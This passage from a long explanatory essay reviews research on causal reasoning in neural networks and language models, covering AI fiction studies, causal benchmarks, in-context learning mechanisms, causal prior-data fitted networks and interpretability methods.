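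Their solution uses the fact that a neuron fires only when its input reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. The neuron stays silent when the input is 9.9 and fires when it is 10.1, but the rest of the brain is in nearly the same state both times. If the average reward is 5.0 in the first case and 5.3 in the second, firing adds about 0.3 to the reward. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, when they compare students who barely passed an exam with students who barely failed it.

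This is real causal inference, and it uses a physical feature of neurons. But Lansdell and Kording demonstrated it with mathematics and computer simulations, so it isn't yet known whether living neurons use it. Even if they do, that won't support Fletcher's claim, because the simulations show that a computer can run the same procedure.

### Short stories written by computers

Fletcher's prediction that no computer would ever write a short story is the easiest part of his argument to test. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models, including GPT-4o, did the same. The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared the passages without knowing who or what had written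 them.

When the models were given only instructions and sample passages, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, but the general readers thought the AI passages were better written. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. After that, the experts chose the AI passage for quality about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%.

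The study is better evidence about style than about plot. The passages were short and the instructions described their events in detail, so the models didn't have to invent a chain of events. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that when readers in the same experiment gave their reasons, general readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts paid more attention to voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

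Other comparisons used complete stories. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by published authors and some by AI, and asked readers to rate them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the readers liked the AI stories better and couldn't reliably tell which were which.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a more careful test with 1,682 people, whom they told who wrote each story, sometimes falsely. Participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed a person had written.

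In longer stories, human and AI writers plot differently. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 published human stories, worked out a writing prompt for each, and had five language models write stories from the same prompts. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. One of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash, then recorded features of every story, such as how the plot ends and how often it jumps in time. A classifier given only these features, with no information about style, was very good at telling the human stories from the AI ones.

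The AI stories spelled out their themes more and had "tidy, single-track plots", and the main character's choices were more likely to decide the ending. The human stories moved around in time more, and their surprises more often changed the meaning of earlier scenes. The AI plots in this study were, if anything, too orderly, not the "word soups" that Fletcher predicted. The models could have learned that order from the many human stories in their training data, so it doesn't prove that they reason about causes as they write.

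Katherine Elkins, who co-wrote the 2022 reply to Fletcher in *Narrative*, still argues in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (2026) that an aspect of plot she calls "narrative causation" is a challenge for current AI architectures. Engineers could change those architectures without changing the logic gates they run on.

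## How language models answer causal questions

A chatbot may well answer correctly when asked whether free toothpaste would increase toothbrush sales, even though it has no experience of running a shop. Its training text includes reports of experiments, explanations and advice, and perhaps Fletcher's essay about Bob. The model could have learned the answer from that text or worked it out.

Recall means repeating a causal statement from the training text, possibly in different words. Reasoning means using a description of what influences what to work out an answer that the training text didn't contain. A model that learned a method from textbooks and applies it to a new case is reasoning, as a student would be.

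Researchers can tell recall from reasoning by asking questions whose answers can't be in the model's training data. They can invent the variables, asking whether giving away daxes will increase sales of feps if glorp makes people buy both. They can also alter the facts, for instance by describing a town where owning toothpaste makes people start to care about their teeth. Free toothpaste would increase toothbrush sales in that town, so a model that repeats the usual answer will be wrong. Researchers can also ask about an experiment that took place after the training data ends, though the data may include similar experiments.

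### Causal parrots

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported strong scores for GPT models on several causal tests. In one, the models saw only the names of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and had to say which influences the other. A model can simply recall the answer, since any encyclopedia gives it. Another test, CRASS, consists of short what-if questions. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) point out that each question typically has a single premise and asks what would have happened without it. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle long chains of events.

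Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models answer causal questions only by recall. The causal hierarchy theorem seems to rule out learning about interventions from passive data, and they look for a way around this limit. In their example, countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. The figures alone can't show whether the chocolate helps. But suppose the data also include a sentence saying that rich countries have more of both, and that chocolate has no effect on prizes. Anyone who has read that sentence can say that eating more chocolate won't win prizes, without having learned anything from the figures.

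A language model treats that sentence as another string of words that tends to appear near "chocolate" and "Nobel". Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only because the facts were in their training data and repeating them kept the training error low. Pearl also noticed that year that models could get causal answers from their training text, and said he had to reconsider his proof.

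Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is unproven. To prove it, they would have to trace the causal facts in the training data and show that repeating them was the best way to reduce the error, a task they call "fiendishly difficult". Their opening claim that language models "cannot be causal" is therefore stronger than their argument supports.

They also tested models on 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 got 45% right and Meta's OPT 20%. GPT-4 got all of them right, but it may have seen the questions, because an earlier version of the study was online before GPT-4 was trained. A smaller experiment included six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 answered all six correctly. Six easy questions can't establish much, but these answers are harder to explain by recall,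 because a model would have no facts about invented things to repeat.

### Inferring causes from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test that does not rely on recalled facts. Each question names several variables only by letters, lists which are correlated, and proposes a causal conclusion. The task is to determine whether the conclusion follows.

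Suppose A and B are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with C. Because the test assumes no hidden variables and no influences that cancel out, it follows that A and B both cause C. Now suppose A and B are correlated but become independent once we know C, as in the toothpaste shop, where C is the wish for clean teeth. It doesn't follow that C causes A, because the shared-motive model and the habit model both fit.

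Jin and colleagues wrote a program that produced more than 200,000 of these questions, and tested 17 models on 1,162 of them. GPT-4 was right 65% of the time, but always answering "no" would have scored 85%, because most of the proposed conclusions don't follow. Only about a fifth of the conclusions GPT-4 accepted were valid. On F1, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the valid conclusions without accepting invalid ones, GPT-4 got 29, the best model 33 and random guessing 20.

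The researchers then trained models further on the rest of the questions. The best one, a version of the older model RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 95. When they reworded the conclusions without changing the meaning, its score fell to 55. When they instead renamed the variables, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, it fell to 68. Someone who had learned the method would give the same answers whatever the variables were called. Premise 2 fits this result well, since training had mostly added links between wordings and answers. But RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, and all 17 models in the first experiment date from April 2023 or earlier.

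### Newer scores on an old test

CLadder, another 2023 test led by Jin, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. A program computes the correct answers from a formal causal model. Some questions contradict real-world facts and others use invented variables, so remembering facts isn't enough.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) gives GPT-4's original score as 70% overall and 62% on counterfactuals, where guessing would get about half right. On a sample of 100 questions, later models that reason step by step before answering did much better, with OpenAI's o1 scoring 89% and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each scoring 92%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), most results for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol are above 90%, though one is as low as 70%.

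The same 2026 study also found that the program that generates CLadder's questions fixes some answers in advance, in ways a model could exploit without reasoning about causes. If, say, every question of a certain type had the answer "no", a model could learn to recognise the type and answer "no". This is a bigger worry for models trained on CLadder's published questions than for others, but it makes a score of 92% harder to interpret.

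CLadder also doesn't test an important part of causal reasoning, which is judging whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that every question supplies the causal diagram and the necessary numbers, so the model never has to make that judgment. A high score shows that a model can do from a description in words what Pearl's inference engine does from formal inputs. It doesn't show that the model can find the right assumptions, which Fletcher thinks only people can do.

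### The same problems for people and models

CLadder is a poor test for comparing models with people, because most people would need a statistics course and a pen and paper to answer its questions. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) used simpler problems that 48 undergraduates had already answered in an experiment published in 2017. Each problem had two independent causes of one effect, just as rain and a sprinkler can both make grass wet.

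Suppose it rains on half of all mornings, the sprinkler runs on half of them regardless of the rain, and the grass is wet whenever either happens. Of the four equally likely kinds of morning, three have wet grass. Rain fell on two of those three, so wet grass raises the chance of rain from 50% to 67%. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance falls back to 50%, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the wet grass. Psychologists call this explaining away. A learner who relied only on association would tend to raise their estimate of rain on learning about the sprinkler, instead of lowering it, since rain, sprinklers and wet grass all seem to go together.

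The problems were about the economy, society and the weather. In one, participants read that living in big cities and having little interest in religion both increase social mobility. Other participants read the opposite, so nobody could rely on what they already believed. People and models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely one factor was, given the others.

Dettki and colleagues measured how internally consistent each set of answers was by finding the causal model of this shape that best matched the answers. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

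| | Explained away? | Correlation with the best-fitting causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | Yes, the most strongly | 0.88 |
| People | Yes, but weakly | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0.73 |
| Gemini Pro | No | 0.67 |

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o came closer to the correct answers than people did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rated one cause as more likely if the other was present, even when the effect was present, which is the mistake critics would expect. People made a milder version of this mistake when they knew nothing about the effect, rating one cause as more likely if the other was present although the two were supposed to be independent. Claude made this mistake least.

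The comparison slightly favours the models, because people answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle. But people reasoned more abstractly in that they treated the two causes as about equally strong whatever the topic. The models' answers varied with the topic, presumably because they drew on what they had read about subjects such as cities and religion. The problems covered only one simple causal structure, which the instructions supplied.

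### Changing a question and changing it back

All these tests need someone to work out the right answers beforehand. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, proposed a check called double counterfactual consistency that doesn't need this. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. For example, a shop that sells three toothbrushes at £2 each takes in £6. If the price doubles, it takes in £12. If the price then halves, it should take in £6 again.

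Lin and colleagues tried this on six fairly small models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. On primary school maths problems, most of the models gave the right first answer more often than they gave matching first and third answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had memorised many of the problems. On questions about short computer programs, the first and third answers generally matched more often than the first answer was right.

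Memorisation is only one possible explanation. In several examples that Lin and colleagues examined, the model went wrong when writing the third question, and in one it repeated the change instead of undoing it. A model can also pass the check without causal reasoning by copying its first answer, because it writes all three answers in one piece of text. When the researchers rewarded models for consistency, they had to stop training early to prevent the models from learning this shortcut.

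The check works better as a filter. When Lin and colleagues had models retry until their answers matched, which took about four attempts on average, accuracy rose for most models on maths problems with an added "what if" condition. Results on altered programs were mixed. The check tests whether a model can carry a change through a calculation, which is only part of answering a counterfactual question about the world. Doubling a price in an arithmetic problem, for example, is very different from predicting what customers would do if the price doubled.

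### What if smartphones had never caught on?

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested six recent models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. The questions came from sites like Quora and the webcomic xkcd's *What If?*. They have no single right answer, so the researchers scored the explanations. GPT-5.4 split each answer into claims and checked whether the answer actually stated each causal link between them. It also checked the answer against a list of points that a good explanation should cover. The final score is the average of the two scores.

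The researchers gave the same models CounterBench, a set of formal counterfactual questions with definite answers.

| | Open what-if questions (score out of 100) | CounterBench (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 52.3 | 76.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 80.0% |

The right-hand column shows how fast models have improved. When CounterBench came out in 2025, Lin and colleagues reported that language models did hardly better than chance on it.

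The scores for open questions are harder to interpret. Half of the score depends on whether the answer spells out its causal links, whether or not they would hold in reality, so an answer can lose marks for skipping an obvious step. GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 therefore doesn't mean that about two thirds of its claims were true. Wang and colleagues didn't score any answers written by people, who also skip steps. The ranking seems reliable, since it stayed the same when Claude Sonnet 5 did the marking, and the scores agreed fairly well with human marking.

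The most common fault in every model's weak answers was a gap in the causal chain, which affected about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. Some answers also drifted from the premise. For example, a model asked to imagine a world without smartphones would start describing the real one. Relying on recall would cause this fault, which affected 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 30% and 39% of the other models'.

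### Training on causal simulators

If models are weak at causal reasoning, more practice might help, but it requires questions with known answers, which are hard to get. For example, nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who had taken a different drug. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) solved this in *CauSim* by having GPT-5 write causal simulators. Each simulator is a structural causal model written as a short program, to which GPT-5 adds one variable at a time, up to ten. Running the program gives the correct answer to any question about interventions or counterfactuals. The variables in the training programs had meaningless four-letter names, so that models could not answer by recalling facts about them.

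The researchers gave these programs to a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and asked what would change if someone set a variable to a new value. They trained the model further on its own correct solutions, starting with two variables and working up to eight. They then tested it on new programs, including some with medical variables, which it had never trained on.

| | Nonsense variables | Medical variables |
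|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model without the training | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5 without the training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The improvement also carried over to medical systems described in English instead of code, where the average score rose from about 12% to 31%. Training on Corr2Cause did not carry over to other forms of the problem, perhaps because those models learned only to give a verdict, while Qwen learned from written-out solutions. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) similarly reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on one set of causal problems did well on CLadder and other tests.

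Even GPT-5.5 got more than half of the nonsense questions wrong. However, an answer counted only if the value of every variable was right, and the models had to trace the programs in words, even though running them would have given the answers. The low scores therefore partly reflect how hard it is to follow a long program without making a mistake. As in CLadder, the models received the causal system and didn't have to discover it.

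Astorga and colleagues also had a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, write its own simulators. It improved about as much with these as with the ones GPT-5 wrote. None of this conflicts with the hierarchy theorem, because a simulator provides the results of interventions as well as passive records.

### Learning causes by being told

People also get most of their causal knowledge from others, as Pearl, Felin and Holweg all accept. Zečević and colleagues suggest that by "understanding" we mean learning from physical measurements, which reading an article doesn't involve. By that standard, hardly anyone understands that higher altitude causes lower temperatures, since most people learned it from a book or a teacher. Zečević and colleagues admit that people simply recall this fact too, and say that where it came from doesn't matter for answering a causal question.

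A better reason to call someone a parrot is that they can only repeat facts, not use them. A child might memorize that people buy toothpaste and toothbrushes because they want clean teeth, without knowing what a giveaway would do. Current models can do more than this child. GPT-5.5 gave complete, correct answers to 45% of questions about meaningless variables, and it could not have read those answers in any article. The conjecture that a model is right only when it has read the relevant fact is therefore false for today's models. Defenders of the conjecture could say that models repeat patterns of reasoning instead of facts, but that would also describe a student who has learned how to solve a type of problem.

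Learning from text affects the mistakes language models make. Zhao and colleagues describe studies in which GPT models inferred causes where there were none. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with phrases like "lead to" and "therefore" but rarely state that two events were unrelated. Qwen models sometimes make the opposite mistake, answering that there isn't enough information even when the text contains the evidence.

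Some of what people and models read is also wrong. Someone who doubts that it gets colder higher up a mountain can carry a thermometer to the top. A chatbot that only answers questions can notice that two sources disagree, but it cannot take the measurement.

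## Learning new causal relations from examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn something that was not in its training text if the prompt supplies examples. Given "blue 4, red 3, yellow 6, green", a model can work out that each number counts letters and continue with 5. This ability is called in-context learning. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) describe it in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* as picking up new associations from the input alone, with no change to the weights.

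Premise 2 is about repairs made in training, such as the step that moved the weight w from 1 to 1.8 in the worked example. But if a user adds three more examples to a prompt, the network's next answer can be better even though its formula hasn't changed, because the examples are part of its input. We can still call the network an equation, but the equation contains a procedure for learning, so we can infer little from that label about what the network can't learn.

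### How a fixed network can learn

Transformers move information between tokens using parts called attention heads. For each token, a head finds other tokens that match it in some way and copies information from them. In most language models, a head can use only the current token and earlier ones, so the model can't use the text it has to predict. Engineers call this causal attention, but the name doesn't refer to causes and effects in the world.

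*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a simple learning procedure that uses two attention heads. Suppose the made-up words "dax fep" appear early in a prompt and "dax" appears again later.

1. A head in an early layer copies to each token a record of the token before it, so "fep" now carries the information that it followed "dax".
2. At the second "dax", a head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a token that followed "dax". It finds "fep" and makes the model more likely to output "fep" next.

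Induction heads work for words that never occurred together in training, because they match and copy whatever is in the prompt. Muşat and colleagues studied how these heads develop in a simplified transformer. They proved that training can change the transformer's weights along only 19 directions, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the prompt's length.

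*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) describes a more surprising procedure, in which attention layers carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that y is 3 when x is 1, and 6 when x is 2, and asks for y when x is 4. The rule is y = 3x, so the answer is 12. Ordinary gradient descent could start with a weight of 0 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, raise it to

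0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5

This weight predicts 1.5 × 4 = 6. An attention layer can reach the same prediction without changing any weight. It multiplies each example's y by that example's x and by the new x, then adds up the results:

0.1 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) = 6

The layer also computes this step's predictions for the two examples and subtracts them from the y values, which leaves errors of 1.5 and 3. The next layer does the same sum with these errors and adds 3 to the prediction, making 9. A third layer adds 1.5, and further layers bring the prediction closer to 12.

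Small attention-only networks trained on simple problems of this kind do learn this method or a faster version of it. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a different method, which uses both the slope and how quickly it changes. In the example, the slope starts at −15 and rises by 5 for each unit of weight, so dividing 15 by 5 gives the correct weight of 3 in one step.

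A third account describes what in-context learning achieves instead of the steps involved. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that a model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. If we think of the concept as a task, the model's output is

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | question, task) × P(task | examples)

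where the sum runs over all the tasks the model could be facing. In the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Turkey:", the task could be to name the capital or to name the largest city, so both Ankara and Istanbul are reasonable answers. Adding "Canada: Ottawa" makes Ankara much more likely, because Canada's largest city is Toronto.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on artificial text. The networks learned from examples in the prompt. Like large language models, they were sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. This account is compatible with the other two, since a network could carry out the inference by copying or gradient descent.

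### How far this describes large models

Induction heads matter in real language models, at least for simple patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well three models predicted artificial sequences with all their induction heads switched off. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. The model with 3 billion stayed above chance, but its accuracy dropped sharply. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

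A model can't answer the letter-counting prompt by copying alone, because 5 doesn't appear in it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, whose activity encodes the task that the examples illustrate. The two kinds are related, but in models of up to about 7 billion weights, learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes that the framework behind the induction-head account covers only attention heads, not the layers of ordinary units.

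The evidence for gradient descent is further from real language. According to *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), it comes from networks trained on random regression problems like the one above, so it shows that attention layers can implement gradient descent, but not that chatbots do. The Bayesian account also began with toy problems, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it to large language models in practical settings. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes transformers that also handled types of function missing from their training, which one might not expect of a model that chooses among familiar tasks.

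Someone who thinks networks use only correlations could accept all of this. Learning that "fep" follows "dax" is a very clear case of association, and doing it without changing weights doesn't make it causal. The more important test is whether a network with fixed weights can work out a new causal system.

### A game of unfamiliar causes

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained a small recurrent network to play a game about causes. A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. In each round, a program drew a new system of five variables, each of which could raise others, lower them or have no effect on them. One variable was always hidden. The network observed the system four times, and then the program set one of the visible variables to −5. The network then picked a variable and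 received that variable's value as its reward, so it needed to predict which would be highest after the intervention.

After training the network, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on 408 systems it had not been trained on. The weights could no longer change, so the network could hold what it learned about a new system only in its internal activity, which changed from step to step.

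In one version, the network could only observe. It could choose a variable and see a case in which that variable happened to be 5, but it couldn't set any variable itself. It still earned more than the best possible player that uses only correlations, whose score the researchers calculated from the exact correlations in each system. Such a player treats an intervention as evidence about causes, as if taking toothpaste off the shelves would stop customers wanting clean teeth. The network beat it only when the variable that the program set had a cause of its own, which is when setting a variable and observing it lead to different predictions.

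In another version, the network could set variables itself, which helped when a hidden confounder influenced the variable in the final question. In a third version, the question was what would have happened in the previous step if the program had set a different variable, with the random influences unchanged. The network did better here when two variables were tied on average, so that the random influences determined which was higher. It had evidently inferred these influences from the previous step, as abduction in Pearl's method requires.

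But influences in the game ran only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, and the network always received the variables in the same order. The network could therefore learn during training the direction of any link, which correlations alone often don't determine.

### Treatment effects from a table

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) and *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) have since applied a similar idea to a practical problem. *CausalPFN* gives the example of an online retailer deciding whether to offer a new customer a 10% discount. The retailer has a table of past customers that records their characteristics, whether they got a discount and whether they bought the item. As with the toothpaste buyers, the customers who got discounts may have differed from the rest.

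A statistician would normally choose one of dozens of methods and fit it to this table. Do-PFN and CausalPFN are transformers that take the whole table as a prompt and estimate the effect in one pass, with no further training. They learn to do this from simulations, in four steps:

1. A program draws a causal system at random.
2. It uses the system to generate a table of passive records.
3. It works out what an intervention on the treatment would do in the same system.
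4. The network receives only the passive table and an individual's characteristics, and predicts the result of the intervention. Gradient descent then corrects the weights.

Robertson and colleagues repeated this for millions of systems, which took 48 hours on a single graphics card. Do-PFN outputs a probability for each possible outcome if someone treats this individual, and another set if nobody does. CausalPFN instead estimates the average outcome for individuals with the same characteristics, as a histogram with 1,024 bars. In both cases, the estimated effect is the average with treatment minus the average without it.

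Some of Do-PFN's simulated systems include hidden confounders, while the simulator used by Balazadeh and colleagues never produces them. To make a training table, Balazadeh and colleagues start with an ordinary table, real or artificial, and use some of its columns as the individuals' characteristics and two others as the outcomes with and without treatment. A random formula turns each individual's characteristics into a probability of treatment, and the program uses that probability to draw who gets treated. The finished table shows only the outcome that matches the treatment each individual received. Treatment depends only on chance and columns in the table, so there is no hidden confounder.

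In the toothpaste shop example, CausalPFN should estimate that free toothpaste sells no extra brushes if it is given the full table, including who wants clean teeth. If it is given only the receipts, its training would lead it to treat the gap between 58% and 22% as the effect of toothpaste. Do-PFN should give a more uncertain answer from the receipts, because its training included both direct causes and hidden motives. These predictions are based on the answers that each kind of training rewards, and nobody has reported running this example.

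### Comparisons with standard methods

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on more than 1,000 simulated tables. For comparison, they trained another network, Dont-PFN, on the same systems to predict outcomes without an intervention. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions much better, so its skill came from the causal training, not just from practice with tables. It did about as well as methods that received the correct causal diagram. When a hidden confounder made the exact effect impossible to determine, its predictions were suitably uncertain.

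Balazadeh and colleagues compared CausalPFN with 11 other methods for estimating a treatment's effect on each individual, using 310 tables with known answers. CausalPFN had the best average rank, 2.3, and the T-learner came second with 3.6. The T-learner is a standard method that fits one model to people who got the treatment and another to people who didn't, then takes the difference between their predictions. It did slightly better than CausalPFN at estimating the average effect across everyone.

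*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) reports a later comparison, though Cresswell also co-wrote CausalPFN. It used data based on a well-known study of job training, with simulated outcomes so that the researchers knew the true effects. It also included CausalFM, another network of this type, and inverse weighting, a standard method that gives some people more weight to make the treated and untreated groups comparable.

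| | Error in average effect, 16,177 people | Error in average effect, 2,675 people | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Inverse weighting | 15% | 8% | Not reported |

Do-PFN and CausalFM estimated effects close to zero, missing most of the real effect. CausalPFN was competitive with the standard methods and much faster, but the T-learner took half an hour mainly because Stith and colleagues allowed that much time for tuning it. The test also suited CausalPFN because the simulated outcomes depended only on characteristics in the table, so there were no hidden confounders.

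*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) shows what happens when that assumption fails. With no hidden confounder, CausalPFN's error was 0.21, against 0.36 for Do-PFN. The researchers also tested the networks on systems with a hidden confounder where the treatment works entirely through a measured intermediate step, which makes it possible to calculate the effect. CausalPFN's error rose to 0.49, while Do-PFN's was almost unchanged at 0.37. A method designed for such systems had an error of 0.23.

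Balazadeh and colleagues found that CausalPFN becomes badly overconfident on kinds of system that its training didn't cover, though widening its range of estimates corrected this in their tests. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) argues that networks of this type cannot distinguish real effects from confounded associations, and that they give a single estimate with no indication of its reliability. The second criticism is wrong about Do-PFN and CausalPFN, which both output a probability distribution. But CausalPFN's distribution doesn't allow for a hidden confounder, so it can be narrow and still miss the true effect.

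Newer networks address some of these problems. Stith and colleagues describe one that can use partial knowledge of the causal diagram, such as that one column influences another, and others that output the range of effects compatible with the data. They also describe work on filtering out columns that were recorded after the treatment and can mislead the networks, like the till's voucher. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) trains networks to predict the outcomes with and without treatment together instead of one at a time.

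### Counterfactuals in the prompt

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether a network can learn to answer questions at Pearl's third level from a prompt. They used the design of GPT-2, an early language model, but trained it from scratch on sequences of numbers. In each sequence, x influences y according to

y = βx + u

where β is the same throughout the sequence and u is an outside influence that differs from case to case. The prompt lists pairs of x and y, points to one of them, and asks what y would have been with a different x.

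Suppose the pairs suggest that β is 2, and the prompt indicates the pair x = 3, y = 7. The outside influence u must have been 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The network is given neither β nor u, so it has to estimate β from all the pairs, work out u for this one, and use both to calculate the new y.

On new sequences, the network's error was close to the lowest possible once the prompt contained enough pairs. Three older types of recurrent network also learned the task but needed more examples. A version with no attention learned nothing useful from the prompt. Spreading the same total of eight attention heads over more layers helped, which makes sense if the network has to copy several values and then combine them. More varied training data also reduced the error, even on test data with a different distribution.

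The task avoids the usual difficulty with counterfactuals because x and y determine u exactly once β is known. Miller and colleagues prove that in all systems with this property, the answer follows from the observed values and the function linking them. The question about Ann's toothbrush is harder because her purchases don't reveal her outside factors. The network also didn't have to discover that x influences y, because every training sequence had the same causal structure.

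### Where the assumptions come from

Much of the evidence supports the objection that these networks handle causes only because people put the causes into the simulators. Dasgupta and colleagues fixed the direction of influence, Miller and colleagues fixed the whole diagram, and CausalPFN's error more than doubled when its main assumption failed. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, as a table grows, a perfectly trained network's estimates reliably approach the truth only if passive data are enough to determine the effect in the simulated systems. They call their assumption of no hidden confounders "untestable" and say users still need expertise to judge whether it holds.

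The best reply is that every causal estimate from passive data needs assumptions, as the rival toothpaste models show. The T-learner also assumes that the table includes every confounder, and a statistician who uses it has to judge whether that is true. The people in the experiments on causal learning didn't start from nothing either, because the researchers told them what the possible causes were. A simulator supplies a range of possible systems, but not the answer for a new one. With the same weights, CausalPFN can find a large effect in one table and none in another, even if the raw correlation is the same in both.

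This reply works against premise 2. Ordinary error correction produced networks that can take a table of correlations they have never seen and give a better answer about an intervention than the correlations alone would give. As with CauSim, this doesn't refute the claim about passive data, because the simulators also supplied interventions and assumptions. It also provides little evidence about chatbots, which weren't trained on millions of tables paired with the effects of a treatment.

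The critic is still right that these networks don't invent new kinds of causes. Suppose the habit model is true and having toothpaste makes people start to care about their teeth. CausalPFN is trained to assume that every characteristic in the table was there before the treatment, so it would wrongly estimate that free toothpaste sells no extra brushes, however many customers the table contained. A person or another AI model would have to think of the habit model and add systems like it to the simulator. GPT-5, for example, wrote the causal simulators in CauSim.

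## What interpretability finds inside trained networks

A network's answers show what it can do, but often not how it does it. Interpretability researchers study the second question by examining the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. People cite their results as evidence that networks have causal models, but these results could support very different claims:

- **The network's own computation has causal steps.** Some of its internal activity brings about other activity, and eventually the output.
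- **The network represents states of the world**, such as the position of the pieces in a game.
- **The network represents what causes what in the world**, so that its internal activity changes in the right way when someone intervenes.

It is trivially true that a network's computation has causal steps. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a network as a structural causal model, in which each part's activity depends on the parts that feed into it. This description also fits a pocket calculator, so it is not evidence that networks reason about causes. But this causal structure does make networks unusually easy to study, because researchers can intervene on any part.

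### Reading and editing

A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a given quantity off a network's internal activity. Suppose a network processes descriptions of the toothpaste shop's customers, and researchers want to know whether it keeps track of who wants clean teeth. They could record its activity for thousands of customers whose wishes they know, then train a probe to predict those wishes from the activity. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activity. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network, so it may compute some of what the researchers attribute to the network they are studying.

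A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the model isn't planning.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers edit the activity that carries it and watch the output. They can set the activity to zero, add something to it, or replace it with activity from a run on a different input. Each of these edits is an intervention in Pearl's sense. If h is the activity, the researchers are measuring

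P(output | do(h = h′))

They can also rerun the network on exactly the same input to find out what it would have done otherwise, which the shop can't do with Ann.

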